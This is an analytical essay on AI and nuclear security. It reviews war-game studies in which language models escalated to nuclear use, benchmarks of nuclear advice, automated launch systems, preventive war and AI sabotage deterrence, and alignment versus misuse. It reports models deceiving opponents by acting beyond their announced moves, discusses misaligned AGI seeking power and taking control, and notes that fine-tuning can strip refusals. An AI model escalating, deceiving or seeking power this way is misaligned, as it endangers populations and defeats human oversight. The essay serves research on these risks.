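In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a stronger army. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

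On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a threat, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

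The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the games it played.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as putting weapons on alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

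Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that an accident turned into all-out war.

### What the 95 percent figure counts

Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models "launched nuclear strikes in 95%" of the scenarios. In Payne's paper, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon or went further in 95 percent of games (20 of 21). This does not mean that 95 percent of the crises ended in all-out nuclear war. Both sides also engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, and Computer Weekly used the number in that sense too.

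The models chose nuclear strikes in at most about 11 percent of their decisions, not 95 percent. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices of a tactical strike or higher on turns before the last of a game. If both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 decisions.

Even if nuclear strikes make up a small share of decisions, a large share of games can include one. The average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include at least one. Real leaders also make many decisions in a crisis, so the share of games with a strike may be the more relevant figure.

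### Threats, concessions and deadlines

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated on its next turn 25 percent of the time. After a tactical nuclear strike, it did so 18 percent of the time according to the paper's main text, or 14 percent according to an appendix. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats, such as warning of retaliation if the opponent advanced, and the opponent de-escalated after 27 percent of them.

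No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did in about 7 percent of decisions.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In games with only a general 40-turn maximum, it reached a nuclear strike in 17 percent of cases and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made the model prefer restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this preference. A developer who had tested the model only without deadlines might have considered it safe.

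The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, players read that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

The scoring encouraged escalation too. On each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating one step further than the opponent was therefore often a good way to win. The tournament is better evidence of what models do when escalation is rewarded than of what they would advise a leader who also wanted to protect cities.

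But the scoring cannot explain everything, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. With only 21 games, the exact percentages are uncertain, but these two games clearly differed.

A model's settings and instructions also affect how much it escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut its average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent, and it then launched no nuclear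 strikes in ten simulations.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such uses of AI are premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals. If adding fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, adding different words might increase it just as easily.

### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, without giving them a game to win. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which concern crises that might escalate. The rest concern arms control, whether a country should build nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another country tries to. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Each model answered every prompt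 five times, producing about 380,000 responses in total.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions:

- no escalation;
- a threat of conventional force;
- the use of conventional force;
- a threat of nuclear force;
- the use of nuclear force.

The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

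GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's tournament but recommended using them in under 2 percent of its benchmark answers. A game involves many decisions, an opponent who may escalate, and a reward for escalating further, while a benchmark question involves a single decision with no score. Neither figure is therefore a good prediction of what the model would advise a real government.

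The answers also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with agreement ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

An officer who asks a model only once would not see that its answers vary. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and three officers each ask it the same question, there is about a 49 percent chance that at least one of them will receive that recommendation. A lower temperature would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

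### Changing the country and the wording

Jensen and colleagues also had the models advise different countries in otherwise identical crises. Averaged across models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 percent of choices for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while the eighth, Claude, did so most often for France and Pakistan.

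Some of these differences between countries may be sensible. Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser would know that. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the models may also have absorbed stereotypes from their training data, and the benchmark cannot separate the two. If American analysts used a model to play North Korea in a war game, and it exaggerated the country's readiness to make nuclear threats, they could end up preparing for a threat that North Korea would not make.

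Wording had a smaller effect. In some prompts, the researchers added that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. When the researchers mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share clearly rose.

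Models that showed restraint in a crisis were not always cooperative at other times. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. When the researchers added a "None of the above" option to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

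### Threats that a machine would carry out

A threat to start a nuclear war with a country that can retaliate is hard to make believable, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, compared such confrontations to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A government might commit itself in a similar way by letting a computer launch its missiles.

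The Soviet Union came close to this with its "dead hand" system, also called Perimeter. Once officers had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the country's leaders, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. Some form of the system may still be active.

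*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that the Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant defensively, to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. The analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs such a system too, because newer weapons leave less time to respond to a first strike.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could also use automation to protect a conquest. *Delegating Destruction* (2026) reports their survey experiments testing this idea, and an earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025), gives fuller results. British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one scenario, Vladimir Putin kept control over the launch, while in the other,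 an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

Each person in the two public surveys saw one version of the threat, chosen at random. The sample of members of Parliament (MPs) was small, so each MP saw both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| Effect of automation | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
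|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the 2023 survey, people read that a computer would make the final decision. The later surveys left this out because a real system might allow someone to override it. This softer wording may have weakened the effects.

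The MPs became less willing to defy the threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation made the MPs less certain of their estimates, or gave them a better excuse for backing down. The evidence that automation makes threats more effective is suggestive but inconsistent. Participants in the surveys read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, which made the threat unusually believable. A real government would find it much harder to prove that it had given up control.

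### The danger of a believable threat

An automated threat deters only if people believe no one can stop the launch, and if deterrence fails, that belief may be true. Suppose a rival has a 50 percent chance of defying an ordinary threat, and a human leader would then carry it out 5 percent of the time. The chance of nuclear use is 2.5 percent. If an automated system would launch 95 percent of the time, it would make nuclear use less likely only if the rival's chance of defying it fell below about 2.6 percent.

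The effect on the MPs was far smaller. If automation reduced the chance of defiance by nine percentage points, from 50 to 41 percent, the chance of nuclear use would rise to 39 percent. This comparison is rough, because an MP's opinion is not a government's decision. An automated system could also launch because of a false alarm, with no officer like Petrov to question it.

A leader might try to avoid this danger by announcing an automated system while secretly keeping an override. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim could make a threat more credible, as long as rivals believe it might be true. But if some governments bluff, others may not believe a government whose system really is automatic. The MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39 percent, when it would be close to 100 percent if the system worked as announced and nobody could override it.

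### What obedience would and would not change

An automated launch system makes a threat credible because it will do what its makers intended even when the result is mass death. An AI with good values might refuse to launch, which would weaken the threat but make the world safer if deterrence failed.

It is harder to say what alignment requires of AI advisers, because experts disagree about the right response to a nuclear crisis. For that reason, Jensen and colleagues did not supply one. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its country lost territory as a result. A leader willing to give up a province to avoid a nuclear strike might call that good advice, but one who cared mainly about territory would not. A model could serve either leader faithfully, but only if it had information about that leader's priorities.

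Two models could also serve their own governments well and still produce a war that neither government wanted. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which built trust. But in the middle of the escalation range, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. A model can serve its own side loyally by deceiving an enemy, but when both sides do this, neither can trust an offer of restraint.

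Even if a government let a rival inspect its AI adviser, the rival could not be sure how the model would behave in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

These results do not show that AI gives worse advice than people do, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their tasks to human participants. People sometimes choose nuclear war in games too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games from 2023 in which military officers, officials and academics could hack an enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The players, like the models, could tell or guess that nobody would die.

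### A test with people making the decisions

A more informative experiment would measure what leaders decide after hearing a model's advice. Researchers could recruit teams of current and former officials and randomly give each team an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. All the teams would face the same crises, with no points for escalating. Some would have a deadline and some would receive a false warning, but the scenarios would otherwise be identical. Jensen and colleagues also want studies of how people and models work together, and they want experts to answer their existing scenarios. Collecting those answers would be a cheaper first step.

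The experiment would have to be large. If 15 percent of teams without an adviser used nuclear weapons, researchers would need about 120 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent among teams with one. They could use fewer teams if they scored how far each team escalated instead of only counting nuclear strikes.

Before the crisis began, each team would also write down its goals, including what it would give up to avoid nuclear war. If teams with AI advisers took greater risks than their goals allowed, the models would be serving them badly, and better alignment might help. If they escalated more while following their goals, more obedient models would not solve the problem.

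## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power or provoke preventive war

Nuclear deterrence would fail if AI let one state destroy or block another's nuclear weapons. Even a mistaken belief that this was about to happen could lead a government to attack first.

### How a state could lose its second strike

In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the analyst Nikita Lalwani calls second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. AI might weaken it by helping an attacker find and destroy weapons before their owner can use them, including those on submarines and trucks. It could also improve missile defenses enough to stop most of the missiles that survive, or help hackers break into command networks so that an order to retaliate never reaches the crews. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would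 bring a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems and overwhelm its other defenses.

Some of this worry is older than today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles had made hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensors and computers were making hidden weapons easier to find. They concluded that shrinking arsenals had become riskier, because a small arsenal leaves an attacker fewer targets.

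In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang extend the worry to superintelligence, which they think could give one state power over all the others. On a Lawfare podcast about the paper, Hendrycks also called a good missile defense destabilizing.

Even imperfect missile defenses can weaken another country's deterrent. Suppose a country has 500 warheads and its rival's defenses stop 90 percent of those launched. If the country launches them all, about 50 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95 percent of them, only 25 are left to launch, and two or three get through. A country may therefore see even a mediocre missile shield as part of a plan to attack it.

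### Why a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect

One missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities, so an attacker that misses even one may suffer a catastrophe. Suppose a country has 12 submarines at sea, and its rival has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The rival has about a 28 percent chance (0.9^12) of destroying all 12, which leaves a 72 percent chance that at least one survives. The table gives the chance of at least one survivor for other invented numbers.

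| Chance of destroying each submarine | 12 at sea | 4 at sea | 1 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Better detection threatens small nuclear powers much more than large ones. Britain and France have four missile submarines each and may each have only one at sea at a given time. Britain has no other nuclear weapons.

The calculation could also be too reassuring for a large fleet, because its submarines may share a design and similar habits. A method that finds one may therefore find them all. Suppose a new method has a 90 percent chance of working against the whole fleet and a 10 percent chance of not working at all. Each submarine still has a 10 percent chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 72 to 10 percent. (If the method fails, though, all 12 survive.)

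Different kinds of weapons help protect against such shared weaknesses. If the country also has mobile missiles, and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying all of those, the chance that something survives rises from 10 to 19 percent. Adding bombers with the same odds raises it to 27 percent.

In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give any leader high confidence in a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that all have to work. It could not test the whole plan under real conditions. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 successful tests in a row to be 95 percent confident that the plan fails less than 1 percent of the time. AI might improve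 simulations, but Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell whether their forecasts were accurate or badly misleading.

The defender can also take countermeasures. Fearon's examples include decoys, unpredictable movements, command systems disconnected from outside networks, and nuclear delivery systems that missile defenses cannot stop. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defenses. Many countermeasures don't require advanced AI, so a state that lost the AI race could still use them. And an attacker that disabled a command network would gain only a temporary advantage unless it also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government.

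If Fearon is right, winning the AI race would bring much less power over other nuclear states than many people expect. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, where size and strength matter most, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state with much better AI could still lose if it cared less about the dispute than its opponent did.

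Fearon's argument is most convincing for large and varied arsenals and weaker for a country with one submarine at sea. Fearon also discusses disarming strikes and missile defense mostly as separate problems, although an attacker who had both would not need either one to be as effective.

It is also hard to say what a superintelligence could not do. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

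### Slow submarines and fast science

Countermeasures help only if they arrive in time. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate, and the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have been deployed.

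Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, write that defense planning depends on keeping two clocks synchronized, one for weapons programs and one for the science available to adversaries. They expect AI to break this synchronization. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020, and they give 2031 as its completion date. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. (Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they are not independent assessments.)

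The tenfold speedup is an assumption, not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great for numerical estimates. After a scientific discovery, an attacker would still have to build working equipment, install it across huge areas of sea and maintain it, and the attacker's factories and shipyards are slow too.

The danger depends on which side can adapt faster. Suppose an attacker needs five years to deploy a new detection system, and the defender learns of it after two. If the defender's only remedy is a new class of submarine that takes ten years to build, the defender is exposed for seven years. If it can protect itself within three years, perhaps by changing how its submarines operate or by adding mobile missiles, it is never exposed. The worst case would be an advance that the attacker could use by updating software on existing equipment, while the defender needed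 new submarines.

Generous and colleagues therefore think it is safer for the United States to prepare many different ways to retaliate, including some it has developed but chosen not to deploy. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

### Why belief alone can be dangerous

A state might attack because of what it believes AI can do, even if the belief is false. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if its rival strikes first, and 60 if it strikes first itself, because the rival would still retaliate. Striking first reduces its expected loss only if it thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to attack.

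Now suppose the government comes to believe that AI would let it destroy most of the rival's weapons, so it would lose only 20 by striking first. A 20 percent chance of a rival attack would then be enough. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives the first government more reason to fear an attack.

Such beliefs are hard to disprove. A state that had learned to track a rival's submarines would keep this secret to prevent the rival from responding, so the lack of an announcement is not reassuring. Pruet and colleagues add that researchers might make an important advance inside a small data center, where a rival would find it almost impossible to detect.

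Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough political advantage to justify the risk. The greater danger is an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident in their second-strike capabilities should be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems.

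Some kinds of uncertainty could make war less likely. Fearon suggests that if AI made hacking more common, every military would be less sure that its own equipment would work, and so more reluctant to start a war. But this deterrent effect would require both sides to be about equally vulnerable.

### The commitment problem

Governments may also choose war without misunderstanding anything. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to grow weaker may fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise to show restraint later.

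Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a net 40 from a war. Suppose also that in five years AI will raise one state's chance of winning to 90 percent. That state will then expect 80 from a war and accept nothing less in a settlement, which leaves at most 20 for the declining state.

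If the declining state cares mainly about the long run, it prefers war now, worth 40, to a peace that will leave it with 20 or less. The rising state would promise it 45 forever, because keeping 55 is better than the 40 it would expect from war today. Both would gain from this deal, but the declining state knows that in five years the rising state could break its promise and demand 80.

Nuclear weapons change the result. If a war does 200 units of damage to each side instead of 10, the declining state expects −150 from fighting now, which is worse than giving up everything in dispute. The rising state would expect −110 from a war in five years, even with a 90 percent chance of winning, so its threat to fight for 80 units would be much less believable. Fearon's two arguments are compatible, because a secure nuclear deterrent makes a shift in power much less frightening and so removes much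 of the motive for preventive war.

The motive returns if leaders expect AI to take away their deterrent. They can still threaten nuclear retaliation today but may not be able to in five years, which gives them a reason to act now. They may also look for an attack too small to start a nuclear war. Suppose the declining state would get 40 units instead of 20 by sabotaging the rival's AI program, but the sabotage might lead to a nuclear war in which it would lose 1,000. The sabotage is worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war is below 2 percent. A government that puts the chance at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent would accept an expected loss of 50 to gain 20.

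### Would an AI race lead to a preventive attack?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, while a preemptive attack aims to strike before an attack that seems imminent. States have made preventive attacks on nuclear programs, but mainly before the target had any nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The United States considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, which makes a preventive attack much riskier.

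In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, RAND's Karl Mueller argues that an AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and deterrence then failed. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than in others, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Mueller and three colleagues also wrote a 2025 article on the subject, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

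China might not want to stop American AI research. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and then try to put it to better use. An attack would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Mueller worries more about small or secret attacks, such as sabotage, because the attacker may hope to avoid blame. A government can discourage them by protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive to its rival. These approaches can conflict, since protecting a data center makes it harder to sabotage but might reassure a rival less than leaving it vulnerable. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power, though AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it to attract investment.

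The risk also depends on how suddenly AI changes the balance of power. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind a leading rival. If AI brings military advantages gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it can live with the result of waiting, but if AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may look less bad than waiting. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND volume, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time, and think uncertainty about any lead would discourage dramatic action.

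Miles Brundage is more worried than Mueller. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and build diplomatic contacts, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its deterrent might feel it had to strike, even with incomplete information.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting AI to provoke a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might provoke a similar response. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced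 chips.

### Peace through mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would disable the project, for example with cyberattacks. Because every country would expect this, none would try. The paper presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist and denies that it is advocating attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

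The theory depends on what rivals think superintelligence could do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon about the strength of nuclear deterrence, they might not expect this, and would have less reason to risk a war by attacking American data centers.

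MAIM also requires states to act on much less certain evidence than nuclear deterrence does. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows that the attack happened, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI system exists. Companies constantly release better models, and no obvious line separates ordinary progress from a bid for world domination. A state therefore risks either attacking a harmless project or waiting until it is too late to stop a dangerous one.

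It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney express doubt in their 2025 critique, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. If an attack delays a project by six months and its owners rebuild at a better-protected site, the attacker may have to strike repeatedly. If each attack carried a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, ten attacks would carry a total risk of about 18 percent.

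Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI program in return may not deter sabotage either because, as Mueller points out, a country losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own program to stop the leader's. A more severe threat might not be believable, especially if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Generous and colleagues note that it is unclear what states' red lines on AI are, or how far an attack on a country's AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict.

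Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing. But MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

### What alignment changes

Rivals have reason to fear that the makers of an advanced AI will lose control of it, or that they will keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Alignment would remove only the fear of losing control, and it could make domination look more likely, because a system that reliably follows orders is a more useful weapon.

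In the earlier example of a declining state, this could make war more likely. Suppose the rising state's AI has only a one in four chance of working, and nobody will know whether it works until a war begins. The rising state's chance of winning in five years is then 60 percent instead of 90. It expects only 50 from a war, so it could accept a settlement that left the declining state with up to 50, which is more than the 40 the declining state expects from fighting now. If alignment makes the AI fully reliable, the declining state can again expect at most 20, so war now looks better to it.

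A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that nuclear deterrence matters more to the outcome of the AI race than AGI does, because the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact. The commentary adds that AGI would be a grave threat to international security, whoever wins, if it undermined deterrence.

Aligned AI could make a deliberate first strike less likely by giving leaders better advice. A leader considering a disarming strike would presumably want an honest answer about whether it would work. If Fearon is right, an aligned system would answer that nobody could be confident of success. But a rival would not hear that advice and might still fear an attack.

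Alignment also does not solve the commitment problem. A government could order its AI never to threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent, but an obedient system would also follow a later order to threaten it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss special AI chips that could support verifiable claims about their own future behavior. These chips might make such a promise more believable if both countries trusted them.

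## When alignment alone does not lower the total risk

Alignment makes it less likely that people lose control of AI, but it can leave the risk of nuclear war and pandemics unchanged or even raise it. The effects are easier to compare if we write the total risk as a sum:

total risk = loss of control + nuclear risk + biological risk

Each term is the chance of a catastrophe of that kind over the same period, with the same number of deaths as the threshold.

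Suppose nuclear and biological risk together come to 2 percent without advanced AI. Misaligned AI adds a 5 percent risk of loss of control, and alignment cuts this to 1 percent. If nuclear and biological risk stays at 2 percent, the total is 7 percent with misaligned AI, 3 percent with aligned AI and 2 percent with no advanced AI. Aligned AI is much safer than misaligned AI, but it is safer than no advanced AI only if it also brings nuclear and biological risk below 1 percent.

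| Nuclear and biological risk with aligned AI | Total risk | Compared with no advanced AI (2%) | Compared with misaligned AI (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | Safer | Safer |
| 1% | 2% | Equal | Safer |
| 2% | 3% | More dangerous | Safer |
| 6% | 7% | More dangerous | Equal |
| 8% | 9% | More dangerous | More dangerous |

Adding the risks counts some events twice. If an AI beyond human control released a pathogen, the disaster would count as both a loss of control and a biological catastrophe. Two separate catastrophes could also happen in the same period. This overlap hardly matters when the risks are small. Independent risks of 1 and 2 percent give a 2.98 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the sum of 3 percent. With independent risks of 30 and 40 percent, the chance is 58 percent, well below the sum of 70 percent.

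A bigger problem is that the terms affect each other. Alignment could lower nuclear risk too, because a government might attack a rival that it fears will lose control of its AI. But alignment could also bring powerful AI into use sooner and more widely, because armies will give more important work to a system they trust and customers will pay more for one that does what they ask. The sum also leaves out dangers such as a lasting dictatorship.

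An estimate in a 2023 forum post, written for an essay contest, puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 12 percent, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. About half of that risk (6.0 of 11.7 percentage points) does not involve loss of control.

This estimate is the writers' judgment, and they gave no range of uncertainty. They started from public forecasts and then guessed how likely each kind of disaster was under different levels of competition and speeds of progress. The half without loss of control includes permanent dictatorship as well as nuclear war and pandemics, and some of it comes from scenarios where the AI is misaligned but people still control it. That half is therefore not an estimate of the nuclear and biological risk that would remain if AI were aligned.

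### When the user is malicious

Making AI more reliable does not prevent misuse, because people can misuse an AI that isn't malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats what a person can do with AI as depending on the person's ability, the AI's ability, and access to outside resources. Developers can use safeguards to limit the AI's help, and governments can limit access to the resources, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders.

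Even modest help can matter if it removes the main obstacle. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the example of a small group of hackers who would otherwise abandon an attack on an unfamiliar system. An aligned model might make the attack feasible by explaining the system and interpreting its records, as it would for any customer. If a project has five steps and the group can manage all but one, raising its chance at that step from 2 to 20 percent makes success ten times as likely.

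### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Alignment might also increase misuse directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this possibility for AGI, by which they mean a system better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Their argument starts from a dilemma:

1. A misaligned AGI would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and it might take control from humanity.
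2. An aligned AGI would do what the people in charge of it want, and they may want to dominate everyone else.
3. People cannot carry out a long plan with a system that does not reliably pursue their goals, so catastrophic misuse seems to require some alignment.

They think the dilemma might be escapable. If an AGI pursued the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody outside the group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some degree of it might prevent a takeover without making misuse easy.

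They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its owners' goals today, while a dynamically aligned one keeps following those goals as they change. Dynamic alignment protects better against a takeover, but it also lets the owners carry out longer and more complicated harmful plans.

Whether alignment raises the risk of misuse therefore depends on the methods people use. Many current methods work for almost any goal. For example, companies use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, and someone with access to the model can use the same method to train it to stop refusing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes a different method, concedes that any technique for shaping a model's values could serve the values of bad actors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative but conclude that some influential alignment techniques,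 if they work, probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The third step is much more convincing when applied to seizing world power than to starting an epidemic. A group that wants to rule the world needs reliable help for months or years, but a trained biologist might need only a few good answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that partial alignment may be enough for a single catastrophic act. If so, most of the added misuse risk could come while alignment is still imperfect, as in this invented example.

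| State of alignment | Loss of control | Nuclear and biological risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too unreliable to use | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Reliable most of the time | 4% | 4% | 8% |
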